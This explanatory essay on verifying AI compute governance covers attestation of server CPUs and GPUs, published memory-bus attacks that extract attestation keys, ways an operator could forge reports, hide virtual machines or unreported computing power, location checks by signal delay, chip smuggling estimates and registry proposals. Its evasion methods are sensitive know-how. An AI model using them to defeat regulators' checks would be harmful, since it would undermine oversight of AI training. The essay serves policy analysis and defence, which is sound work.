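Even if a regulator ran every part of the checking, the operator would still have physical control of the chips. A cloud company relies on guards, locked racks and vetted staff to keep anyone from tampering with the hardware that signs the reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says that Amazon and Microsoft run data centres about as secure as Google's, and that a random attacker could not walk in and attach equipment to a server. But the guards work for the operator, and they will let its technicians in if the operator wants to tamper with a server.

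### What an operator could do with a copied key

A signature is evidence about a chip only if no copy of the private key exists outside that chip. An operator that obtained a copy could use an ordinary program to sign the regulator's fresh nonce together with whatever measurements the regulator expected. The certificates would be genuine, so all four of the verifier's checks would pass, even though no hardware had measured anything.

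The manufacturer could revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovered the theft, and reports forged with it would look the same as genuine ones. A regulator with a list of chips would notice if the same key signed reports for thousands of them. An operator would therefore need many keys to hide a whole cluster, so the cost of extracting each one matters.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

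In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, on the confidential-computing features of server CPUs (SGX and TDX on Intel's chips, SEV-SNP on AMD's). Each attack used a small device fitted between the processor and its memory. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory, while TEE.fail also worked on servers with the newer DDR5, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

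| Attack | Memory | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors; AMD also issued an advisory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors; AMD SEV-SNP, including on Zen 5 processors |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the equipment for *TEE.fail* for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, and say a hobbyist could do the same. They recovered attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", which means fully patched and trusted. With such a key, they could sign a report with any contents. According to the Ritual employee's essay, they forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

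The researchers also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation without extracting the GPU's own key. Nvidia's scheme relies on the CPU's attestation to verify the software that uses the GPU. The researchers used their forged CPU reports to present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications then passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

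Extracting a GPU's key would probably be harder. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) say it may be possible with specialised laboratory equipment, but they do not demonstrate it on an Nvidia chip. They also cite an Nvidia white paper to show that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced physical attacks.

### How Intel and AMD responded

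Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation, also because the attacks are out of scope. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to guard against.

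The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a tenant who trusts the cloud company's building, but it does not help a regulator whose suspect owns the building. Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text, so someone watching the memory can learn from repetitions. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update to the processor's internal code could change how it encrypts memory, so Intel cannot fix the servers already in use.

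In an April 2026 technical paper, Intel says its memory encryption only partly protects against physical attackers who try to read data, and does not protect against those who replace current data with an older copy (Intel, 2026). Intel suggests that programmers mix changing random values into sensitive data, which takes extra storage.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a different flaw, which could let an attacker with physical access run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's server chips. AMD considered this attack out of scope too, but it released firmware updates as an extra layer of defence.

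An operator may not need to open a server to forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported on a 2026 attack called Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud host could forge AMD attestation reports using only software.

### Which machine sent the report

After disclosing their attack, Chuang and colleagues observed that projects relying on these processors began checking whether a server was in a known cloud data centre. An ordinary attestation report cannot show this, because it certifies what code is running but gives no evidence of where (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, *Mind the Gap*, 2026).

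An operator could forward the regulator's nonce to a compliant server in another building and return a genuine report about the wrong machine. If the regulator knew the identity of the GPU it meant to check, it would reject an answer from any other chip, but it still couldn't tell whether that GPU had moved since the last inspection.

Identifying every component separately does not solve the problem either. *Proof of Cloud* describes how an operator could combine valid reports from several machines so that they appear to come from one. *TEE.fail* demonstrated something similar with a GPU attestation borrowed from another computer.

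Cloud and chip companies have started to offer ways of linking a report to a data centre:

| Method | How it works | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Google's host registry | The verifier looks up the CPU's identifier in a public list of Google's machines | Google's list |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | A signed statement says that a particular CPU belongs to a named owner | Whoever signs the statement |
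| The design in *Proof of Cloud* | The verifier compares the CPU's report with one from a TPM that the cloud company has certified, to confirm that both came from the same machine | The cloud company's certificates and its physical security |

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to do the registry check. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the check to its verification library, but says that users must still trust the hosting provider.

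*Proof of Cloud* treats the data centre as a disinterested third party, on the grounds that a provider that attacked its own hardware would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That reasoning fails when the operator is hiding its own violation.

Intel's scheme could suit a regulator better, because the signer does not have to be the owner. The draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) separates the two roles, so an inspector could visit a data centre, identify its CPUs and sign the statements instead of the operator.

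But the statement would be out of date if the operator moved the machine the next day. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that an operator could take an endorsed machine out of its data centre and still pass until the statement expired or someone updated the inventory. Bronk and colleagues provide no built-in way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years unless the signer chooses otherwise. A regulator could choose a much shorter period but would then have to inspect more often.

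### Measuring distance by signal delay

Signal delay offers a way to check location between inspections. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that servers in known places send challenges to a chip and time its signed replies. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance:

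d ≤ v × (T − t) / 2,

where d is the distance from the server to the chip, v is the signal's speed, T is the round-trip time, and t is the time the chip takes to process the challenge. Dividing by two leaves the time for a one-way trip.

Suppose that 10 milliseconds (ms) of the round trip remain after the regulator subtracts the processing time, so the signal had 5 ms to travel each way. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per ms, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. Replies to servers in other cities would give further limits, and the chip must lie within all of them.

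An operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows, so it can only make a chip look farther away. Adding 4 ms in this example would raise the chip's maximum possible distance from 1,000 km to 1,400 km. IAPS suggests setting a deadline for replies. If a chip missed it, the regulator could not rule out that the chip was in a forbidden country.

The regulator must choose v and t carefully. Some radio links carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, which would make the limit in the example 1,500 km. Using this higher speed would be safer, but more chips whose owners reported their locations honestly would then fail to prove where they were. From a modest number of trials, IAPS thinks this could happen more than half the time. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In an IAPS example, data travels 11,050 km from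 Moscow to New York, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart.

An operator can more easily fool methods that estimate the chip's most likely position than methods that only set a maximum distance. It could delay its replies to some servers but not others, or use a private fibre line that is faster than the ordinary internet. IAPS cites research in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

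A copied key defeats even the maximum-distance method. The operator could send the GPU abroad and leave a cheap computer with the copied key in the approved building, where it would answer each challenge on time. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each challenge to the GPU, and the extra distance would cause a detectable delay.

IAPS still recommends the method for export controls. It estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and would deter smugglers who fear being caught. For treaty verification, however, it says the software or hardware would have to be provably secure.

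### Recognising a GPU without its key

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences, so that a copied key would no longer be enough. Their program makes the GPU's many processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip, and the program records it as a fingerprint.

Someone would have to register each chip before its sale by running the program with many different random numbers, called seeds, and storing the resulting fingerprints. Later the regulator would send one of the seeds, compare the chip's answer with the stored fingerprint, and time the reply. The regulator could use each seed only once, because the operator could save the answer and send it again. Weekly checks for five years would require 260 seeds per chip. With eight runs per seed, as in the study, registration would take about 100 minutes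 per chip.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs to register the GPU and the other two to test whether they could recognise it.

| Test | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| The better match from two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

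In another test, on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

These are promising results for a first attempt, but the task was fairly easy. The program had to pick the right GPU out of 24, while a regulator might need to distinguish hundreds of thousands. The study did not measure how often the program would mistake an unregistered GPU for a registered one. Tee and Happel also say researchers still need to find out whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes in temperature, and whether an operator could simulate a chip well enough to fake its answers.

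Timing is a more immediate problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while location checks depend on milliseconds. An operator that ran the program 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide another 2,900 km of fibre. Tee and Happel recognise that an operator might speed up the program by improving the code or overclocking the chip. To be useful for checking location, the program would have to be much quicker or almost impossible to speed up.

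Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the chip, not the software it had loaded. To check the software, the regulator would still depend on signed measurements, which an operator with a copied key could forge.

### Trust in the manufacturer

The regulator also has to trust the manufacturer that issues the keys, since the verifier accepts any chain of certificates that leads back to the manufacturer's root. Nvidia has this role for its GPUs, and *Proof of Cloud* describes a similar one for Intel, whose certification service links each CPU's key to a genuine Intel platform. A manufacturer could certify a key that existed only in software, and that key would pass the regulator's checks. It could also make legitimate machines fail the checks by revoking their certificates.

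The Ritual employee's essay argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every CPU they sell, and that a government could secretly force them to hand it over. The author admits that this is speculative and offers no evidence that it has happened. But an outside regulator would struggle to prove that a manufacturer had kept no copies of the keys.

A national regulator can often accept this risk. The US Commerce Department, for example, has legal power over Nvidia and can investigate it. The risk is much more serious between rival states. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit AI training and to verify each other's data centres by attestation. If the American data centres used Nvidia chips, China would have to trust that Washington had not ordered Nvidia to certify false keys. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese data centres that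 used Chinese chips.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest that future chips generate their root keys from physical variations unique to each chip, and that manufacturers let others verify their hardware and software. Inspectors from both states could then register each chip's public key at the factory, without relying on the manufacturer's certificates. They would still have to confirm that the chips matched the published design and contained no hidden way to extract the keys.

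## What the reports cover and what they leave out

Even if the regulator has solved the problem of copied keys and every report it receives is genuine, it learns only which firmware and software the reporting chips loaded. To enforce a limit on AI training, or a ban on renting chips to certain customers, it also needs to know what the machines did after they started, what else ran alongside the attested software, and whether the operator has unlisted chips.

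### Intended software and permitted use

Google attests a machine to check whether it loaded the software Google intended. A regulator wants to know whether the machine is doing something the rules forbid, which this check does not establish, because an operator can break the rules with the software it meant to run.

Two servers might boot the same firmware, operating system and training program, but one then trains a small model to read medical scans while the other trains part of a model that exceeds a legal limit. Their boot measurements are identical because the hardware takes them before either server loads its data and model. Shavit (2023) observes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

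Legal limits on training often count operations, the additions and multiplications the chips perform. A hash recorded at start-up is the same whether the program then runs for an hour or a year, so it can't be used to tell how many operations the chips performed.

For rules about deployed models, the regulator could require a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing method could leave out something that matters. For instance, if the server hashes the weights too early in the loading process, two models that behave differently could have the same hash, even if the hash function is sound.

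Shavit proposes that a chip's firmware take occasional snapshots to show what the chip has trained. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy the part of the model in its memory to the operator's storage, and record a hash of the copy where the operator could not alter it. If the operator could predict the timing, it could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. The operator would also keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector could later check that the transcript leads to the recorded weights, partly by repeating short stretches of the training.

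Shavit left two problems open. Researchers had no provably secure way to detect a faked transcript, and the firmware could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and the regulator could rule out violations only on the monitored chips.

### Settings outside the measurement

Even if the regulator only wants to know which software is running, a report can be wrong about this if the measurement leaves something out. WhatsApp's Private Processing uses AI to summarise users' messages inside isolated virtual machines, and is designed to keep the messages from everyone else, including WhatsApp's owner, Meta. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the system before its launch and reported 28 issues, eight of them of high severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private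 Inference*, 2026). Several would have let an attacker defeat the protection while the attestation still passed.

One flaw involved a configuration file that the system loaded after the hardware had taken the measurement. The file contained environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. The variable LD_PRELOAD tells Linux to load extra code into a program, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used it to add code that sent a copy of every message to a secret server. The measurement would not have changed, because it covered neither the configuration file nor the added code.

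Another issue involved the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor, the software that creates and manages virtual machines, could have supplied false tables that listed a nonexistent device. The virtual machine would then have given this device access to protected memory, from which an attacker could have taken messages or encryption keys.

The system also relied on AMD's firmware to report its own version number. An attacker who had compromised an old version could have made it report a newer one.

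Meta now rejects dangerous environment variables and compares the firmware version with a certificate signed by AMD. It also added a bootloader that checks the ACPI tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues and partly resolved four. It left the other eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity, and explained why.

Trail of Bits considers these implementation errors, not basic flaws in the technology, but expects other companies to repeat them. Meta had good reason to fix them because it was promising users privacy. An operator with something to hide might introduce the same errors on purpose. It could show the regulator a program that logs all computing power but leave the setting that switches off the log outside the measurement. The regulator would therefore have to examine every file and setting that the program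 reads, as well as its source code.

Boot measurements also miss changes made after start-up, such as programs that an attacker replaces after taking over the kernel. According to Gloria Z, Tinfoil reduces this risk with a small measured program that runs first. The program enforces the settings in a configuration file that the measurement covers, collects the GPUs' own attestations and adds the results to the signed report. A regulator could require something similar, but would still learn only how the server was set up, not what its users did with it.

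### A second virtual machine on the same server

A cloud server can run several virtual machines at once, and each isolated machine has its own attestation. After starting one that passes attestation, the operator's hypervisor could start a second that runs a forbidden model without monitoring. The first machine's report would still be accurate, but it would not cover the second, because the isolation that protects the first machine also prevents it from detecting the second. A tenant using the first machine has no reason to object, since its data remains safe, but the regulator would miss everything the second machine did.

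Gloria Z illustrates the problem with a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each of which performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator leaves 1% of this computing power out of its reports, the calculation is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations per second in total

1% of 10¹⁹ = 10¹⁷ unreported operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

A draft treaty from MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The hidden 1% could reach that limit in under four months if the GPUs ran at full speed, or in about 290 days at 40% of that speed.

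| Unreported share of the 10,000 GPUs | Operations per second | Days to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10¹⁶ | 1,157 |
| 1% | 10¹⁷ | 116 |
| 5% | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 23 |
| 10% | 10¹⁸ | 12 |

To rule out a hidden run of this size within a year, the regulator would have to account for about 99.7% of the data centre's computing power. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, it would have to account for about 99.97%.

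Higher compute limits leave more room for error. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The hidden 1% of a data centre's work would need about 32 years to reach that threshold. Missing it would therefore be a serious failure under the MIRI treaty but a minor one under the California law.

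### Accounting for a data centre's computing power

Compute accounting is a proposed way to find unreported work. The regulator would compare the operations that the chips performed with those that the operator declared:

U = M − D,

where U is the unreported computation, M is the total that the regulator measures or estimates, and D is the total for all declared jobs.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest estimating M with sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. The operator would not control these sensors, and inspectors could add them to existing data centres. The regulator would also need to check D, because an operator could hide work by exaggerating the size of its legitimate jobs. Rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs would help expose this.

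The difficulty is precision. If power readings gave the total only to within 5%, undetected work within that margin could reach 10²⁴ operations in 23 days. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's power use and expected chip efficiency as an open problem. They designed their methods to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, but 1% of the example data centre is only 100 chips.

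Counters inside the chips could give more detail, but Gloria Z points to attacks that use such counters to extract secrets from isolated virtual machines. She also describes surprise challenges, in which the regulator has a GPU run a quick calculation on the model it is supposed to hold. A GPU with a different model in memory could not return the result in time.

A simpler option is for operators to keep a register of their jobs, listing the model, project and size of each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as weak because an operator could probably fake the entries. Gloria Z counts completeness among the hardest problems in AI verification and says it has no settled solution, even in a data centre the regulator already knows about.

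### Declarations, sales records and missing chips

Google knows which machines it owns because it buys, installs and repairs them. A regulator has to rely on what operators declare and what sellers record. An operator can leave chips out of its declaration, and a sales record may list only the first of several buyers. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

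The buyer's name also may not show who controls the chips. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two Nvidia customers based in California had Chinese owners.

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to reconcile the records. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

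The public evidence does not settle what happened to the other 50,000 chips. But investigators knew to look for them only because they had import figures to compare with the audit. If they had relied on a declaration from Megaspeed that listed only 86,000 chips, none would have seemed to be missing.

Reported server shipments can also be compared with electricity supplies. Grunewald notes that the servers that reportedly went to a Bangkok firm in the Super Micro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total.

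### What random inspection can find

A regulator with a good list does not need to inspect every chip. If the operator has diverted a fraction f of the listed chips, and an inspector checks n chips at random, the probability of finding at least one diverted chip is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fraction f of the chips has been diverted, each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is where it should be, so the probability that all n checks miss the diversion is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of the chips diverted, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of detecting the diversion (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

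| Share of listed chips diverted | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list, so 300 would work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. The regulator must choose the chips itself, and the inspector must be able to recognise a substitute, since the operator could put a replica with a matching serial number in the rack.

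The formula covers only chips on the list. If an operator owned 12,000 chips and declared 10,000, the inspector could never select the other 2,000. The inspector could check all 10,000 declared chips and find every one in place.

Shavit uses similar mathematics to estimate how many inspections would catch a forbidden training run. Here, f is the share of an owner's chips that took part, multiplied by the probability that a participating chip had saved a snapshot. Shavit assumes that a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and aims for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. If an owner had 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, catching a run of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 3,000 inspections a year. Catching a run 50 times larger would take only 60, because it would involve far more of the chips.

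Shavit also considers a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021, so the staffing is plausible, but the estimate depends on snapshot firmware in the chips and a complete list of their owners.

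For export controls, where the question is only whether a chip has moved, timing signals may be cheaper than sending inspectors. Tavenner reports that CSET researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing signals in any of them. But signal timing works poorly while chips are in transit or storage, as Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, whereas inspectors can at least visit a warehouse.

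### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives an idea of how incomplete a regulator's list could be. It estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimated number of smuggled chips is lower, about 466,000, because many were newer and faster than the H100.

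Epoch AI approached the total from two directions and used repeated random simulations to allow for uncertainty in its assumptions.

| Estimate | Starting point | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | The number of sellers in China and how much each sells | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
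| Combined | A weighted blend of both | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced the figure to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to include undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of all diversion, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers this rate the largest source of uncertainty in the diversion estimate.

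The resale estimate was the number of sellers multiplied by their likely sales, plus an allowance for buyers who had arranged their own smuggling.

The two estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent because some of the same chips may appear in both. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list. The fate of Megaspeed's missing chips is disputed, so the model includes the possibility that none reached China.

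Trade statistics offer some evidence of chip smuggling to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap does not prove smuggling, because countries can record the same trade differently for innocent reasons.

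Individual shipments are much harder to find in public records. The investigative non-profit C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million in total. It said its findings almost certainly understated the true volume.

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power. A list of China's chips based only on legal imports and domestic production would miss that share, which could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half across Epoch AI's 90% range. The sellers' records might include many of the smuggled chips, but under the name of a front company in another country.

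### Proposals for a chip registry

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a registry in which each advanced chip gets a physical identifier during production, and producers, sellers and resellers must report every transfer. If an operator bought 12,000 registered chips but declared only 10,000, the registry would still list the other 2,000, and a random inspection could select one that the operator couldn't show inspectors.

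A registry of advanced chips is practical because few factories make them. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen that could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or below. Inspectors could monitor production there and follow the chips through packaging and sale. Ansari compares such a registry to the system that tracks nuclear material.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the last recorded holder of a missing chip responsible for it, which would give each company a reason to check its buyers. Random audits from factories to data centres would test the records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds customs checks and surprise inspections for hidden chips. It also acknowledges that AI chips are easy to carry, that they have many civilian uses and that factories ship millions of them each year.

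A new registry would not cover chips already in use. Some of them lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them. An operator could also combine old, unregistered chips with new ones in the same training run, and Rahman says recent methods allow this without making the model worse.

Small clusters could escape a registry that covers only large ones. The MIRI treaty would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulation, two clusters of exactly that size, connected by an ordinary internet link, exceed 10²⁴ operations within about two years, using hardware that would cost $1.6 million. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take 34 small clusters and about $31 million.

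Those figures rest on experiments with much smaller models, and Rahman acknowledges considerable uncertainty above 10²⁶ operations. The simulation is more convincing at the lower limit, which needs only two clusters. Rahman recommends adding a memory threshold for registration, so that an operator cannot stay below the limit by using many older chips with large memories. This would raise the cost of evasion at 10²⁵ operations by about half but would not prevent it.

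Other objections concern privacy and trade. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting the registry to certain chips or large quantities, to avoid tracking individuals. The technology industry group ITI opposes compulsory tracking of exported chips, arguing in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that customers would see it as US government control and buy from other countries. Rules that several governments administered together might answer part of this objection, but they would take longer to agree on.

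Even a complete registry would not show who was using a chip, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the same objection to location tracking. Avellar therefore proposes verifying a chip's location, user and use separately. She recommends verifying users through closer checks on who owns the companies that buy chips. To verify use, she suggests comparing a customer's stated purpose with public records of its business. This could expose an implausible buyer but could not show what a particular chip had computed.

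## When the operator withholds the raw measurements

With a complete registry, a regulator would know which chips should report. The regulator would also need to see what those chips reported, but an operator may hand over only a list of passes and failures and withhold the measurements behind it. Honest operators have good reasons for doing this, and a dishonest operator can cite the same reasons to hide a violation.

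### What raw evidence gives away

RFC 9334 mentions only briefly that a verifier might misuse the evidence it receives. To fill this gap, *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026) proposes rules against "coercive" attestation, in which a verifier extracts information that the device's owner would not otherwise disclose.

Firmware versions are sensitive because they show an attacker which known flaws to try. Suppose version 7 of a server's firmware fixes a flaw in version 6. If a regulator collects evidence from 10,000 servers and 1,200 of them still run version 6, it has a list of 1,200 servers that are open to attack, and so would anyone who stole its files. Even a count of restarts can be useful to an intruder, since an increase may confirm that an attack worked.

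Evidence from a whole fleet would also reveal a good deal about the operator's business:

| Part of the evidence | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|
| Chip keys, certificates and serial numbers | How many chips the operator has and when it adds or replaces them |
| Models of the attached devices | How the operator builds its servers |
| Hashes of the operator's own software | When the operator changes a program and how widely it uses it |
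| Hashes of tenants' software | How many machines a tenant uses and when its work starts and stops |

Anyone who reads the hashes can track a program across machines, even though a hash does not reveal the program's code. If one tenant's software appears on 500 machines in May and 5,000 in June, the tenant is probably expanding.

Ounsworth and colleagues propose that devices encrypt sensitive evidence so that only an approved verifier can read it. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers but does not limit what the verifier learns or how long it keeps the data.

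### Why a refusal proves little

An operator can reasonably point out that it cannot take back raw measurements once a regulator has read them. It may also have promised its tenants confidentiality. Under a treaty between rival states, the operator may fear an attack by the inspector's own government more than by anyone else.

The regulator can reply that a company renting chips to a banned customer would give the same reasons. The operator is withholding the measurements that would settle the question.

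For example, suppose that 5% of operators are breaking the rules and that all of them refuse to share evidence, but so do 80% of the honest ones. The probability that an operator that refuses is breaking the rules is then

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 6%,

which is hardly more than the 5% the regulator started with. If operators could prove their compliance without giving up their secrets, fewer honest ones would refuse. With only 10% of them refusing, the probability would rise to about 34%, and a refusal would be a good reason to inspect.

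### What a verdict leaves out

Ounsworth and colleagues recommend telling a relying party only what it needs to know. A company that wants to know whether a device meets its security baseline should receive "baseline satisfied" rather than a list of component versions. This works well when the relying party trusts whoever did the checking. But if the operator checked the device against its own baseline, the answer means only that the operator approves of its own software.

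A regulator might want stricter reference values than the operator uses. For example, it might reject firmware with a debugging feature that the operator's engineers find useful. It cannot apply its own standard if the operator shares only a verdict instead of the measurements.

Without the raw measurements, the regulator also cannot recheck old reports when someone finds a new flaw. Suppose that two servers pass the operator's check in January, and that in March researchers discover that version 6 of the firmware lets users switch off the log of computing power. The regulator cannot tell from the January reports whether either server was running version 6.

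| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware in January | Version 6 | Version 7 |
| Operator's verdict in January | Pass | Pass |
| What the January evidence shows in March | The log may be incomplete | The flaw did not affect this server |
| What the January verdict shows in March | Nothing about the flaw | Nothing about the flaw |

Gloria Z argues that once developers have found and patched a firmware flaw, auditors should immediately treat machines on the older versions as insecure. A regulator that received only verdicts would have to ask the operator which machines were running those versions.

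The regulator also can't compare measurements between machines. If 9,990 servers report one set of measurements and ten report another, the ten deserve a closer look even if the operator accepts both sets, but a list of verdicts shows the same result for all 10,000.

### A verdict from a third party

An operator might let an independent company read evidence that it would not show a government. The regulator would give the company its reference values and send a nonce to the operator's server. The server would sign its evidence and encrypt it for the company, so the regulator could forward the evidence but not read it. The company would check the evidence and return a signed verdict that included the nonce, the rules it had applied and an expiry date.

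Having a third party check the raw measurements lets the regulator set the standard. If the third party keeps the evidence, it can also recheck old reports and compare machines. The regulator has to trust the third party to check honestly, and the operator has to trust it not to leak anything.

The manufacturer could judge the measurements, and Nvidia already issues pass or fail verdicts on its own GPUs. The manufacturer knows its firmware best, but it also sells chips to the operators it would be judging. An audit firm paid by the regulator would have less reason to be lenient, though it would need the manufacturer's help to interpret the measurements.

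Verification services already exist, so a regulator could adopt this method fairly quickly. Common rules on which verifiers may read which evidence are less developed. Ounsworth and colleagues published their first draft of such rules in June 2026, and it is not yet a standard.

### Attesting a property instead of a program

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. In 2004 Sadeghi and Stüble therefore argued for property-based attestation, in which a machine shows that its software has some required property, such as recording every job. The operator can then keep private exactly which software it runs.

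*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes two later designs. In the first, from 2006, a trusted party inspects the software and signs a certificate for it. The second, from 2008, needs no trusted party. The participants agree on a public list of acceptable configurations, and the machine proves that it has one of them without revealing which. But somebody must still inspect every configuration before it goes on the list, and the owner of proprietary software may not allow that.

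Imamura's own proposal replaces the human inspector with a program that runs in an isolated environment, where the hardware can attest to what it did:

1. The operator gives its secret source code to a build program, which compiles it. The hardware signs a certificate that links the hash of the source code, h, to the measurement of the finished program, b.
2. The operator gives the same source code to an audit program, which runs a set of tests. The hardware signs a second certificate, which links h to the test results.
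3. A server running the finished program reports its measurement, m.
4. The regulator checks that m = b, and that both certificates contain the same h and the same build settings.

If everything matches, the server is running a program built from source code that produced those test results. The regulator has seen neither the source code nor the finished program.

The regulator must still trust the isolation hardware, and the build and audit programs must be public so that it can inspect them. It should also choose the tests itself. Otherwise, as Imamura warns, a developer could run many audits and submit only the favourable ones.

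The tests have limits too. If a tool feeds a program many random inputs and nothing goes wrong, this shows only that the tool found no fault in the time it had. Imamura's prototype checks the syntax of Python scripts and runs a security scanner on them. It would be much harder to write a test of whether a large training program records all its work.

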